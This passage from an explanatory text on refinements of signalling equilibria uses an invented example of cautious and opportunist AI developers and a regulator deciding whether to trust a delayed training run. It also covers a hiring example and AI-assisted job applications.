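Divinity therefore allows any belief from 0.3 to 1. (Banks and Sobel also allow averages of the beliefs obtained this way, but these don't widen the range here.) An observer whose belief stays at 0.3 inspects, so neither type gains by delaying, and the pooling equilibrium survives.

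Divinity can't remove this equilibrium at any prior. The observer inspects punctual developers only if its prior for the cautious type is at most one half. Under divinity, it can keep that prior after a delay, and so respond in the same way. The plaintiff's case differs because a settlement of 5 is worth accepting from anyone, while a settlement of 3 is not.

The derivation assumes, debatably, that every type expects the same response, which Banks and Sobel acknowledged might seem odd. Suppose a cautious developer thinks its chance of being trusted after a delay is 0.2, while an opportunist, perhaps because it has better lobbyists, thinks its own is 0.6. Only the opportunist delays, so the regulator should assign probability 0 to the developer being cautious, which is outside the range from 0.3 to 1. A regulator that relies on thresholds is assuming that both types expect the same response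 from it.

Banks and Sobel then repeat the procedure. Once the observer's belief is restricted to the smaller set, the sender can expect only responses that are best under some belief in that set. A type that would gain only from some other response may then no longer have a reason to take the unexpected action. In the running example, a second round changes nothing, because inspection and trust are each best for some belief between 0.3 and 1.

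A variant of the example, also invented, shows what the second round adds. Suppose a delay costs the opportunist 5, and the observer has a third response, a grant worth 6 to either developer if it joins a supervised programme. The observer prefers the grant to inspection only when its belief in "cautious" is below 0.2. The opportunist couldn't gain from delaying if the response were trust, which is worth 4, but it could if the response were the grant, so the intuitive criterion doesn't rule out the opportunist. In the first round, the cautious type gains under every response that would tempt the opportunist to delay, so the belief in "cautious" can't fall below 0.3. An observer whose belief is at least 0.3 never offers the grant. In the second round, the opportunist therefore has no response left from which it could gain, and the observer must conclude that the developer is cautious.

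### From readier to certain

Universal divinity removes divinity's dependence on the prior by allowing the observer only the beliefs that divinity would allow under every possible prior. If the prior probability of the cautious type is p, divinity allows beliefs from p to 1. A prior of 0.99, for example, excludes every belief below 0.99. Only a belief of 1 is allowed under every prior, so the observer must be certain that a developer that delays is cautious. The observer then responds with trust, the cautious type gets 3 instead of 0, and pooling fails. In the lawsuit, the plaintiff must be certain that a low offer came from an innocent defendant, even if 99 in 100 defendants are negligent.

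The condition called D1, which Cho and Kreps introduced in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, reaches the same result directly. The observer gives no weight to type t if there is another type t′ such that

D(t) ∪ D⁰(t) ⊂ D(t′)

In words, t′ would gain under every response that leaves t at least as well off. The opportunist is at least as well off whenever q is 1/2 or more, and the cautious type gains throughout that range, so D1 rules out the opportunist.

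A stricter condition, often called D2, compares t with all the other types together. The observer gives no weight to t if every response in D(t) ∪ D⁰(t) also lies in D(t′) for some other type t′, which can differ from one response to another. *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games* (Cho and Sobel, 1990) defines universal divinity by this condition, but the original definition also includes the repeated rounds. With two types, D1 and D2 are identical because there is only one other type to compare with t.

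They give different results in a three-type example from Wolitzky. A firm of high, medium or low quality decides whether to hire a worker. The worker doesn't know the firm's quality but wants to match it, working hard for a good firm and little for a bad one. A firm gets 0 if it doesn't hire and the following payoffs if it does.

| Firm's quality | High effort | Medium effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
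| High | 16 | 1 | −2 |
| Medium | 8 | 6 | −4 |
| Low | 4 | 1 | −1 |

In one equilibrium no firm hires, because the worker would take any offer as a sign that the firm is low-quality and make little effort. Suppose instead that the worker would choose high effort with probability 0.2 and low effort otherwise. The low-quality firm would break even by hiring, the high-quality firm would gain 1.6, and the medium one would lose 1.6. If the worker would choose medium or low effort with equal probability, the low-quality firm would again break even, but the medium one would gain 1 and the high-quality one would lose 0.5. Neither of the better firms gains in both cases, so D1 does not rule out the low-quality firm. D2 does, because at least one of the other two gains whenever hiring leaves the low-quality firm at least as well off. Once the worker rules out the low-quality firm, they never choose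 low effort, so every firm would gain by hiring and the equilibrium fails.

D1 is a much stronger restriction than divinity. An observer that applies D1 to the delayed run treats the developer as though it had expected a chance of trust between 1/4 and 1/2, the range in which only the cautious type would delay. If the developer expected a higher chance, both types would delay and the belief should be 0.3. Universal divinity doesn't justify ignoring that case. It requires the belief to be acceptable under every possible prior, including priors that nobody in the game holds, even though the observer knows that its own prior is 0.3. Banks and Sobel presented divinity as a minimal restriction, and it is much easier to defend than universal divinity.

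### Why the ratio matters and not the cost

So far trust has been worth 4 to both types. Suppose instead that the opportunist is about to sell shares to the public, and a regulator's trust just before the sale is worth 10 to it. A delay still lowers the opportunist's payoff by 2, twice as much as the cautious type's, but the opportunist's threshold is now 2/10, or 0.2, below the cautious type's 0.25. If the developer expected a chance of trust between those two figures, only the opportunist would delay. D1 therefore rules out the cautious type, so the observer must conclude that a developer who delays is an opportunist. The observer then inspects, and the pooling equilibrium survives.

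D1's conclusion reverses when the opportunist's threshold, 2/v, equals the cautious type's threshold of 1/4, which happens when v, the value of trust to the opportunist, is 8. If v is 7.9, the observer must be certain that the developer is cautious, and if v is 8.1, the observer must be certain that it is an opportunist. At exactly 8, D1 imposes no restriction. Divinity reverses at the same point, but the change is less drastic. The permitted probability that the developer is cautious moves from between 0.3 and 1 to between 0 and 0.3, so the prior of 0.3 is allowed on both sides. A regulator that knows only that a share sale makes its trust worth between 6 and 12 to an opportunist can't use D1 to infer the developer's type.

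The example shows that a costly signal can be unconvincing even if the wrong type loses more by sending it. A type takes the action if the chance of a good response, multiplied by the value of that response, exceeds the loss from acting. An opportunist with a great deal to gain may therefore be readier to act even though it loses more. Comparing losses between types also creates a technical problem. An analyst can double all of one type's payoffs without changing anything that type would do, but this doubles its loss, so the test could give a different result when behaviour had not changed. Comparing ratios of loss to value avoids this problem because doubling the payoffs leaves the ratio the same.

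The comparison is less sensitive to what developers get by keeping to schedule. If a punctual developer already receives trust with probability r, then a type with cost c and value v gets rv by being punctual, and its threshold is

(rv + c) / v = r + c/v

In the earlier case, the regulator has staff to inspect only four developers in ten, so r is 0.6. With trust worth 4 to both types, the thresholds rise from 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.85 and 1.1. The opportunist's threshold is now above 1, so even certain trust would not tempt it, which is why the intuitive criterion could rule it out. If trust is worth 10 to the opportunist, however, its threshold is 0.8 and it is still the readier type. Staffing adds the same amount to both thresholds, so their order never changes and the regulator can compare the types without knowing exactly how lenient it has been. But it needs to know whether both types have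 faced the same chance of inspection.

The formula also shows why these tests can't narrow beliefs after an announcement for which c is 0 for every type. All the thresholds are then equal, so no type is readier than another to make the announcement. Banks and Sobel prove that divinity allows every belief after an unused message of this kind.

### The order of strength, and whether anything survives

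The tests can be compared by the condition under which the observer must assign less probability to a type t. None of them restricts the observer's beliefs if no type could gain from the action.

| Test | Condition on type t | Belief required |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive criterion | t would lose under every response | No weight on t |
| Divinity | Another type gains under every response that leaves t at least as well off | Odds of t against that type no higher than before |
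| D1 | The same as for divinity | No weight on t |
| D2, or universal divinity | Some other type gains under each response that leaves t at least as well off | No weight on t |
| Never a weak best response | Some other type gains under each response at which t exactly breaks even | No weight on t |

The conditions become easier to meet towards the bottom of the table, so the tests remove more equilibria. Wolitzky points out another reason why D1 is stricter than the intuitive criterion. D1 requires the same response to deter every type from the unexpected action, while the intuitive criterion lets each type fear the response that is worst for itself.

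Strategic stability requires that an outcome survive small mistakes by the players. Except in games with coincidental payoffs, a stable outcome passes all the tests in the table. The reverse doesn't hold, and Banks and Sobel construct a game with an equilibrium that is universally divine but unstable.

Stability also addresses the worry that a strict refinement might reject every equilibrium of some game. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, who defined stability, proved that every finite game has a stable set of equilibria. Banks and Sobel showed that every equilibrium in a stable set is divine, so every finite signalling game of the kind they study has a divine equilibrium. The same argument shows that these games have equilibria that pass the stricter tests. *The never-a-weak-best-response test in infinite signaling games* extends the result to some games with infinitely many possible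 actions by treating them as limits of finite ones.

Banks and Sobel wrote that they were not convinced the further restrictions imposed by stability were plausible, and Cho and Sobel said that they had a stronger intuition about the outcomes that survive D1. Cho and Sobel particularly disliked that the last test in the table can rule out a type and then reject the equilibrium because that type, and no other, would like to take the action once the observer no longer suspects that type. D1 and D2 do not have this problem, because an equilibrium passes either test if it would still be an equilibrium in a game where only the remaining types could take the action.

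In many applications, the stricter tests all give the same result. Cho and Sobel call a signalling game monotonic if all types rank the observer's responses, including random mixtures of them, in the same order. In such games D1, universal divinity and the never-a-weak-best-response test give identical results. If the game is also finite, they agree with strategic stability except when payoffs happen to coincide. A game is always monotonic when the observer has just two responses and every type prefers the same one. The running example therefore stays monotonic however many types the regulator adds, as long as they all prefer trust to inspection. Each type's set D then consists of every probability of trust above its threshold, so the type with the lowest threshold is readier to act than every other type, and D2 rules out nothing that D1 doesn't. The hiring example is not monotonic, because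 the three firms all prefer more effort to less but rank mixtures differently. The high-quality firm prefers a small chance of high effort to an even chance of medium effort, and the medium firm prefers the reverse.

### When D1 leaves a single outcome

Cho and Sobel also worked out when D1 leaves only one outcome. In their main result, the sender's action and the observer's response each vary along a continuous scale. Every type prefers a higher response, and the observer gives a higher response when it thinks better of the sender. A better type is also always more willing than a worse one to move to a higher action, which economists call the single-crossing condition. Given these conditions and some regularity in the payoffs, each type in the one remaining outcome separates from those below it, giving up only as much as it must to deter imitation. The exception is that if there is a highest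 possible action, some of the best types may all take it.

In the previous section's education model with three types, the intuitive criterion could not remove the equilibrium where the lower two types earn 1.36 without schooling and the top type gets 3.27 units of schooling. D1 removes it by comparing the wages that would tempt each type to get one unit instead. The lowest type would need 2.36, the middle type 1.86 and the top type 2.24. Since the middle type would accept the lowest wage, employers must take a worker with one unit for a middle type and pay 2. That leaves the middle type with 1.5 after the cost of schooling, which is more than the 1.36 it earns without schooling, so it would deviate and the equilibrium fails.

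When actions or responses come in a few fixed steps, several outcomes can survive D1. The running example has two such equilibria if the prior for the cautious type is raised to 0.6. In the first, everyone keeps to schedule and the observer trusts them, and no developer could gain by delaying. In the second, everyone delays and is trusted, but the observer would inspect a developer that kept to schedule. The cautious type gets 3 in the second equilibrium and the opportunist gets 2, so the cautious type would need a 3/4 chance of trust to be willing to keep to schedule, while the opportunist would need only 1/2. D1 therefore attributes punctuality to the opportunist, and the second equilibrium passes too, though both types would be better off in the first. Letting the developer delay by any number of days would not by itself rule out the extra equilibria. Cho and Sobel show that many pooling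 equilibria survive when the action is continuous and the observer has two responses, because a good type that already receives the better response gains nothing by distinguishing itself.

Where the single outcome exists, it doesn't depend on how common each type is, which Sobel calls unreasonable. In the education model with two types, the able worker always gets one unit of schooling and is left with 1.5. Suppose only one worker in a thousand is of the lower type. If nobody went to school, employers would pay everyone 1.999, but under D1 the able workers still get schooling to distinguish themselves. If there were no lower-type workers, the able workers would get 2 and no schooling. Similarly, D1 predicts that cautious developers would keep doing just as much to prove themselves to regulators when opportunists had almost disappeared. Sobel mentions other refinements that select pooling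 here, but some games have no equilibrium that satisfies them. Cho and Sobel warn, for related reasons, that adding a new type with a very small probability may change the selected equilibrium dramatically.

Eső and Schummer (2009), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, give some independent support for the outcome D1 selects, since they do not compare how readily each type would act. They look for unexpected actions that an observer could interpret in only one way, because exactly one set of types would gain from them whatever the observer believed about the probabilities within that set. In monotonic signalling games, the only outcome with no such actions is the least costly separating outcome, which is the one D1 selects.

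### Pooling when the better type's advantage comes and goes

Under the single-crossing condition, the better type's advantage grows steadily with the action. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) studies a case where the advantage does not grow steadily. Job applicants of high or low ability submit written applications, and an employer sees the quality of the writing but not how the applicant produced it. A company sells AI assistance for a membership fee and may also charge for use. Low-ability applicants save more effort per page, so they are the first to find the fee worth paying.

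In an invented example, each unit of quality costs the less able applicant 4 and the more able one 3 if they write unaided. The AI tool has a subscription fee of 6 and no charge for use, and editing with it costs them 1 and 0.6 per unit, respectively. The less able applicant therefore subscribes from a quality of 2 upwards, and the more able one only from 2.5.

| Quality | Cost to the less able applicant | Cost to the more able applicant | Difference |
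|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 11 | 9 | 2 |

The more able applicant's advantage rises to 2, falls when its rival starts to use the tool, and doesn't recover until quality reaches 5.

Suppose that being recognised as able is worth 10 to either type of applicant, and that nine applicants in ten are able. If everyone submits work of quality 2 and receives the average assessment, worth 9, the less able are left with 1 and the more able with 3. Now suppose one applicant submits work of quality 2.2. Without an AI tool, this would cost a less able applicant 8.8 and a more able one 6.6, so they would need assessments worth more than 9.8 and 9.6 respectively to be better off. Because the more able applicant would gain from a lower assessment, under D1 the assessor would attribute the better work to that type, and pooling would fail. The tool cuts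 the less able applicant's cost to 8.2, so that applicant now needs an assessment worth only more than 9.2, which is below the more able applicant's 9.6. Under D1, the assessor then attributes the better work to the less able type, and nobody gains by exceeding the common standard.

A more able applicant could still prove its ability by exceeding a quality of 5, but producing that quality would reduce its payoff by at least 3 more than before, and full recognition would raise its assessment by only 1. Pooling therefore survives D1. Separation fails here because the more able applicant would have to produce a quality of 4 to deter imitation, but under D1 an easier application of quality 2 would also be attributed to the more able applicant, so it would switch to that quality.

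Vaccari gives the general conditions for this kind of pooling. The less able must find the common standard worth meeting for an average assessment, and the more able must lose at least as much by getting past the dip as full recognition would add. If only six applicants in ten are able, an average assessment is worth 6, and the less able would not all give up 8 to share it. D1 then leaves one outcome, in which three in eight of the less able match the common standard and the rest submit a basic application. With other numbers, pooling and separation can both pass D1, and Vaccari then selects pooling by an additional rule that favours outcomes the applicants prefer.

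A second signal can undo the effect if AI doesn't help with it. Vaccari's example is a supervised work trial, where the more able applicant keeps an advantage however long the trial lasts. If the employer can extend the trial slightly, an able applicant can reveal their ability by accepting the extension, so pooling survives only when every applicant already takes the longest possible trial.

The length of a developer's delay could have the same kind of dip. The first month might hurt an opportunist most, because its rivals overtake it then and further months do little more harm. If a cautious developer finished its safety work in that month and then lost as much from further delay as the opportunist, a slightly longer delay would no longer be evidence of caution, and D1 could leave both types delaying for one month.

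## From a test's verdict to a probability about the sender

When a developer in the running example delays its training run, D1 requires the observer to be certain that it is cautious. This certainty is only a step in a proof by contradiction. The proof assumes that every developer keeps to schedule. Under D1, the observer would take any developer that delayed for a cautious one and trust it, so cautious developers would delay, which contradicts the assumption. It follows that not all developers will keep to schedule. A regulator can't use the certainty as a forecast, because the proof doesn't show which developers will delay once they know that delays earn trust.

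### What happens when the observer acts on the test

Suppose the observer trusts every developer that delays. A cautious developer then gets 3 by delaying and an opportunist gets 2, while any developer that doesn't delay is inspected and gets 0, so everyone delays. Only three in ten developers are cautious, so trusting them all loses the observer 0.4 on average. If the observer inspects those that delay instead, delaying only lowers a developer's payoff, and developers stop delaying. Under D1, the observer would again have to attribute the next delay to a cautious developer, and the cycle could start over.

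In any equilibrium where some developers delay, opportunists must delay only some of the time. If they never delayed, the observer would trust every delay, and opportunists would start delaying. If they always delayed, the observer would inspect, and they would stop. Opportunists must therefore be indifferent between delaying and not delaying, as they are in the semi-separating equilibrium described earlier, where they delay with probability 3/7 and the observer trusts a delay half of the time. The cautious type loses less, so it always delays.

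Out of 100 developers, all 30 cautious ones delay, and so do 30 of the 70 opportunists. The observer trusts half of these 60 developers and inspects the rest, along with the 40 that keep to schedule. Since some developers delay and others don't, neither action is off-path in this equilibrium, and D1 has nothing to test. The game's only other equilibrium is the one in which every developer keeps to schedule, which D1 rejects.

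The observer's payoffs determine the belief of one half. If only one developer in ten were cautious, opportunists would delay one time in nine, and half of the developers that delayed would still be cautious. But suppose the observer lost 3 instead of 1 by trusting an opportunist. It would then trust a developer only if it put the probability of caution at 0.75 or higher. With a starting probability of 0.3, opportunists could delay only one time in seven, and a delay would raise that probability to 0.75. A regulator with more to lose from misplaced trust therefore gets stronger evidence from a delay, provided developers know how much it has to lose.

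The observer gains nothing on average from this evidence. When its belief is exactly one half, trusting is worth no more to it than inspecting, so its expected payoff is 0, just as when everyone keeps to schedule. Only the cautious developer benefits, with an expected payoff of 1 instead of 0.

### How likely is it that the sender is cautious?

The running example now has four answers, all calculated with the same payoffs and the same prior of 0.3.

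| Basis | Probability that a developer that delays is cautious | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive criterion | Anything from 0 to 1 | Which types could have gained from a delay under some reasonable response? |
| Divinity | From 0.3 to 1 | Which beliefs make sense if both types expected the same response? |
| D1 | 1 | Which type would delay for the smaller chance of trust? |
| The equilibrium that survives | 0.5 | What share of the developers that delay are cautious, once everyone knows how the observer responds? |

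Only the last figure is a frequency that a regulator could check against records. The other three rows describe a delay in an industry where nobody otherwise delays. If delays are an established practice and developers have learned how the regulator treats them, the regulator should start from 0.5. It would be a mistake to apply D1's certainty to an industry where opportunists have already learned to delay.

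A first delay is harder to judge, because the observer needs to know what response the developer was expecting. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer of either type expects a chance of trust that is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A cautious developer delays if that number is above 1/4, which has a probability of 3/4. An opportunist delays if it is above 1/2, which has a probability of 1/2. Bayes' rule then gives

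p(cautious | delay) = (0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.39

and the observer inspects. If developers expect a chance of trust somewhere between 0 and 0.6 instead, the probabilities of a delay fall to about 0.58 for the cautious type and 0.17 for the opportunist. The belief rises to 0.6, and the observer trusts. So a delay is better evidence of caution when developers had little hope of a reward for it. A regulator that had publicly praised another company's delay the month before should be more sceptical than one that had never mentioned the subject.

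### Stiglitz's objection

The economist Joseph Stiglitz raised an objection that applies to both the intuitive criterion and D1. If observers would treat an unexpected action as a sign of a good type, they should also infer something about anyone who does not take it. The tests change the observer's belief after the unexpected action but not after the expected one.

*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* works through the objection in the education model with two types. Suppose one worker in ten has low ability and produces 1, while the others produce 2. If nobody gets any schooling, employers pay everyone 1.9. Now suppose a worker gets 0.15 units of schooling, which costs a low-ability worker 0.15 and a high-ability worker 0.075. Even at the top wage of 2, a low-ability worker would net only 1.85, less than the 1.9 they would get without schooling. A high-ability worker could net 1.925.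 Under the intuitive criterion, employers must therefore conclude that the worker has high ability, so pooling fails.

But if high-ability workers are now the ones with 0.15 units of schooling, a worker without schooling must have low ability, and employers should pay that worker only 1. Low-ability workers can then no longer earn 1.9 without schooling, so they would rather get 0.15 units too, since passing for high-ability workers would leave them with 1.85. Once both types have 0.15 units, employers can pay only the average of 1.9, which leaves high-ability workers with 1.825, less than they had at the start. A high-ability worker who foresaw this would not have gotten the schooling.

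Wolitzky's version of the objection is that if players can make the kind of speech Cho and Kreps imagined a sender making, the game should include those speeches and the conclusions that others draw from them. The learning models described earlier avoid this problem because unusual actions actually occur in them.

Cho and Kreps reported the objection in their article, and Kreps was still cautious about such tests in 2023. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* quotes a passage in which he wrote that what counts as intuitive is largely subjective, and that readers have to judge for themselves which restrictions they find appealing.

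The tests have a better defence than intuition if they describe how an established practice breaks down. The first worker to get 0.15 units of schooling meets employers who still pay everyone else 1.9. Until that wage falls, the schooling is worth getting for a high-ability worker but not for a low-ability one, so the practice of getting no schooling is vulnerable whatever happens afterwards. The resulting belief may be right about the first worker with unexpected schooling, but this defence gives little reason to apply it to the hundredth.

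In the running example, imitation begins even sooner. A low-ability worker copies the schooling only after their old wage has collapsed, but an opportunist who is certain to be inspected has nothing to lose and would copy a delay as soon as it was trusted.

### Comparing one equilibrium with another

Several theorists have responded by requiring that an unexpected action make sense as part of some other equilibrium, where the beliefs after all actions are consistent with one another. In *Belief-based refinements in signalling games*, Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993) argued that some earlier tests had problematic logical foundations and proposed the "undefeated equilibrium" instead. Roughly, the test applies when no type takes an action in one equilibrium but some types take it in a second, where all of those types do at least as well as in the first and at least one does better.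 An observer who sees the action should then attribute it to those types, in the proportions in which they would take it. If the first equilibrium depends on a different belief, the second defeats it.

The difference from D1 shows up in the running example when the prior for the cautious type is 0.6. As the previous section explained, D1 then allows an equilibrium in which both types delay, although both would be better off in the equilibrium where both are punctual and trusted. Since both types prefer the punctual equilibrium, an observer who sees punctuality should conclude that either type would choose it, keep its belief that the sender is cautious at 0.6, and trust the sender. This defeats the equilibrium in which both delay.

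In the education model with two types, separation leaves a high-ability worker with 1.5 whatever the mix of workers. Under pooling without schooling, the same worker would earn the average product, 2 − p, where p is the share of workers with low ability. High-ability workers therefore prefer pooling when p is below one half, and the undefeated outcome changes at p = 1/2. Perri (2014), in *Reconsidering Spence*, considers a version where schooling also helps match workers with suitable jobs. There too, the share of more able workers affects whether the result is pooling, useful signalling or wasteful signalling.

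Streb (2018), in *Credible signals*, derived a similar rule from a puzzle about favourable priors. An established firm wants to keep a rival out of its market, and the rival's prior is already pessimistic enough to keep it out. The firm has no obvious reason to pay for a signal of strength, but in some equilibria it does. Streb proposes that a deviation should restrict beliefs only if it belongs to an alternative equilibrium that leaves the sender at least as well off. In the education example, this rule excludes the worker's 0.15 units of schooling, which looked profitable only if nobody else reacted to it.

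Comparing equilibria in this way has some experimental support. In *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, Schmidt and Buell (2014) had participants make business decisions in a setting where a firm knows more than an outside investor. The intuitive criterion predicted their choices poorly, and undefeated equilibrium described them better. The result comes from one kind of business decision, so it is only weak evidence about how AI companies behave, but it counts against treating the intuitive criterion as a description of how people normally reason.

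Types may disagree about which equilibrium is better. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* deals with this by working out how one type's departure affects those that stay. In the three-type education example used earlier, everyone earns 2.1 if nobody gets schooling. In another equilibrium, the upper two types get the same amount of schooling, which leaves the middle type with 1.85 and the top type with 2.13. At first only the top type prefers this. But once the top type has left, the workers without schooling produce 1.36 on average, so the middle type does better by following. This "unravelling" builds Stiglitz's point into the test, since it takes account of what staying put would reveal. In this example D1 selects full separation, which gives the three types 1, 1.5 and 2, all less than the 2.1 they would get if nobody went to school.

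In the running example, with its original prior of 0.3, the same test favours the equilibrium in which half of the developers that delay are cautious. The cautious type gets 1 there, compared with 0 in the equilibrium where no developer delays, and the opportunist gets 0 in both, so neither type has a reason not to delay. A regulator therefore has a second reason to start from 0.5, one that doesn't depend on D1.

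### Letting types deviate together

D1 compares types without accounting for how common they are. *Perfect sequential equilibrium* (Grossman and Perry, 1986) uses that information. The observer looks for a group of types that might all have taken the unexpected action, and applies its prior odds within that group. If the response to the resulting belief would benefit every type in the group and no type outside it, the observer should adopt that belief, and an equilibrium that depends on a different one fails.

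This makes the prior matter, but it can leave no equilibrium. Suppose one worker in ten has low ability, and high-ability workers separate by getting 1 unit of schooling. If both types switched to 0.2 units, employers would pay 1.9, leaving the low type with 1.7 instead of 1 and the high type with 1.8 instead of 1.5, so separation fails. Pooling without schooling also fails, because a high-ability worker can still set themselves apart from low-ability workers by getting 0.15 units.

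Cai, Riley and Ye (2006) use a milder version in *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test*, considering only types whose usual actions lie next to the unexpected one. They wanted a test for signals that reveal what a sender loses by acting but only partly reveal what the observer cares about. For example, two consultants might find a qualification equally hard to obtain, although one would be worth more to a client. Any response that tempts one to obtain it would also tempt the other, so D1 cannot tell them apart and neither can credibly claim to be the better one. Cai and colleagues treat them as a group with an average value. A regulator could do the same with two developers that lose equally by delaying but differ in how dangerous their models are.

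Their test also takes account of a favourable prior. In one example, 99 consultants in 100 produce 200 and the other produces 100, and signalling costs the better ones only slightly less. The better consultants have to give up nearly half of what they produce to separate themselves, but they would earn 199 if nobody signalled. Cai and colleagues consider this outcome unreasonable, and it fails their test because both types would gain from moving together to a very small signal. If signalling costs the better consultants half as much as it costs the others, separation passes only when at least half of all consultants are of the less productive type. When separation fails, no equilibrium passes. Cai and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the test then at least doesn't exclude pooling in favour of a worse outcome.

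Eső and Schummer object to using the prior after an unexpected action because one type may be better than another at working out how an observer would interpret it. The prior odds would then no longer apply. In their test, described earlier, they therefore look for a single group that would gain whatever the observer believed about the odds within it. Every type outside the group must lose under at least one such belief.

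One of their examples shows how this can be stricter than D1. An employee, who is equally likely to be good with numbers or not, decides whether to take an MBA. Without the degree, the employee stays an assistant, which is worth 2. An employer who sees the degree can make the employee head of finance or head of human resources, or keep them as an assistant on higher pay.

| Employee | Head of finance | Human resources | Higher pay |
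|---|---|---|---|
| Good with numbers | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Not good with numbers | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The employer wants a numerate employee in finance and the other type in human resources. In one equilibrium nobody takes the degree, because it would lead to a job in human resources. This equilibrium passes D1 and even strategic stability. But if the employer took the degree as a sign of numeracy, the numerate employee would get 5 from taking it and the other type would get 0, so only the numerate employee would want to take it. No other group of types meets this condition, so the equilibrium fails the test.

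In the running example, the same test is weaker than D1. If the observer concluded that a developer that delayed was cautious, it would trust the developer, so an opportunist would also gain by delaying. The cautious type therefore can't identify itself by delaying. The two types can't count on gaining together either, because an observer that suspects both may believe that the opportunist is more likely and inspect. No credible deviation exists, so the equilibrium in which everyone keeps to schedule survives. Because the opportunist would imitate the cautious type, the observer never reaches the certainty that D1 gave, which was useless as a forecast for the same reason.

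### When the prior is already favourable

The tests disagree most when good types are common. The table gives their results for the education model with one low-ability worker in ten and for the running example with a prior of 0.6.

| Test | Outcome in the education model | Can an equilibrium last in which every developer delays? |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Separation | Yes |
| Credible deviations | Separation | Yes |
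| Perfect sequential equilibrium | None survives | No |
| Local credibility test | None survives | No |
| Undefeated equilibrium | Pooling | No |
| Persuasiveness | Pooling | No |

The tests in the lower four rows avoid making nearly everyone give something up to be distinguished from a few bad types, but they have other problems. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* describes a game with three types in which four equilibria pass D1, but none is undefeated or perfect sequential. Three equilibria in that game also form a cycle, with each more persuasive than the next.

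A regulator that expects most developers to be cautious should therefore be wary of treating punctuality as a bad sign just because D1 permits it. If the regulator already trusts punctual developers, each of them gets 4, the most any developer can get in the example. No type could gain by delaying, so none of these tests restricts what the regulator may believe after a delay. A developer that delays anyway can't have been trying to earn trust, since it already had it, and the regulator should look for a reason the model leaves out, such as a late delivery of chips or an alarming test result.

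## When the sender makes mistakes or does not know the game

A developer may delay a training run because it has misjudged its own losses or the regulator's likely response, or because somebody made a mistake. The tests described so far exclude these possibilities by assuming that the sender knows the game and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Under that assumption, the observer can infer that the sender is the type with the best reason for taking the action.

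### What the tests assume about the sender

The tests assume that the sender maximises its payoff and that the observer knows that payoff. In the running example, an opportunist loses 2 by delaying and needs a chance of trust of 1/2 to make delaying worthwhile. If its managers underestimated how far rivals would pull ahead and expected to lose only 0.8, they would delay for any chance of trust above 0.2, which is below the cautious type's threshold of 0.25. A regulator that had calculated the true loss correctly would then draw the wrong conclusion, because the managers act on the loss they expect.

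The sender must also know how the observer responds to ordinary behaviour, because the tests compare the sender's payoff from the unexpected action with its payoff from ordinary behaviour. In the pooling equilibrium, the observer inspects every developer that keeps to schedule. A cautious developer that wrongly thought the observer trusted half of them would expect a payoff of 2 from keeping to schedule, and would delay only if its chance of being trusted after a delay were above 0.75. An opportunist that knew the truth would delay if that chance were above 0.5. Battigalli and Catonini (2022), in *The Epistemic Spirit of Divinity*, point out that players can form a shared expectation about ordinary play from long-run data on repeated encounters, but a newly created AI regulator and the companies it oversees have no such data.

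Divinity and the stricter tests add a third assumption, that every type expects the same response to the unexpected action. An earlier section gave an example in which this fails because opportunists have better lobbyists. Battigalli and Catonini consider two defences of the assumption. The first is that the sender formed its expectations before learning its type and hasn't changed them since. This doesn't cover senders that knew their type before they faced the game, and a company usually knows its priorities long before it considers a particular delay. The second is that an observer with no idea how type would affect expectations may as well reason as though it had no effect. A regulator that knows which developers have better lobbyists can't use this defence.

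Without the third assumption, the others justify little of the comparison between types. Battigalli and Catonini cite an earlier result by Battigalli and Siniscalchi, who assumed only that players are rational and share an expectation about ordinary play. Those assumptions lead only to a repeated version of the intuitive criterion.

### A weaker form of divinity

Battigalli and Catonini make the third assumption explicit and work out what follows from it. In their account, an observer who sees an unexpected action looks for a theory of the sender that explains it. The theory must keep the prior over types, and the sender's expectations must not depend on its type. As far as possible, the theory must also treat the sender as rational and as reasoning about the observer in the same way. Every divine equilibrium outcome meets these requirements, but some outcomes that divinity rejects also meet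 them.

One reason is that divinity treats each unexpected action separately, as though the sender's only alternative were to behave as usual. Battigalli and Catonini use an example to show what this misses. An employee is good or bad with equal probability and can stop at a bachelor's degree or go on to a master's or a doctorate. The employer then offers a junior, middle or senior job. An employee with a bachelor's degree and a junior job gets a payoff of 0. The table gives the payoffs after further study, with the employee's first.

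| Employee and degree | Junior job | Middle job | Senior job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, master's | −2, 3 | 2, 5 | 7, 3 |
| Bad, master's | −3, 3 | 1, 2 | 6, 0 |
| Good, doctorate | −5, 3 | −1, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Bad, doctorate | −8, 3 | −4, 2 | 1, 0 |

In one equilibrium, everyone stops at a bachelor's degree and gets a junior job. The employer would offer a junior job to someone with a master's and a middle job to someone with a doctorate, so no one is better off studying further.

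Divinity rules out this equilibrium. Whenever a bad employee would rather take a master's than stop, a good one would too, so a master's can't make the employer think worse of the employee. If the probability of a good employee is at least one half, the employer does best to offer a middle job, and good employees would then take the degree.

But suppose employees expect a job that matches their degree. A good employee then expects a payoff of 2 from a master's and 4 from a doctorate, and takes the doctorate. A bad employee expects 1 from either, so only bad employees might stop at a master's. An employer who reasons this way is right to offer a junior job to someone with a master's. If bad employees choose between the two degrees at random, one doctorate in three belongs to a bad employee, and a middle job is then a best response to a doctorate. The equilibrium therefore survives. In *Rethinking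 Strategy*, an article published by Bocconi University, Costa describes divinity's predictions as arbitrarily restrictive when the sender has at least three choices.

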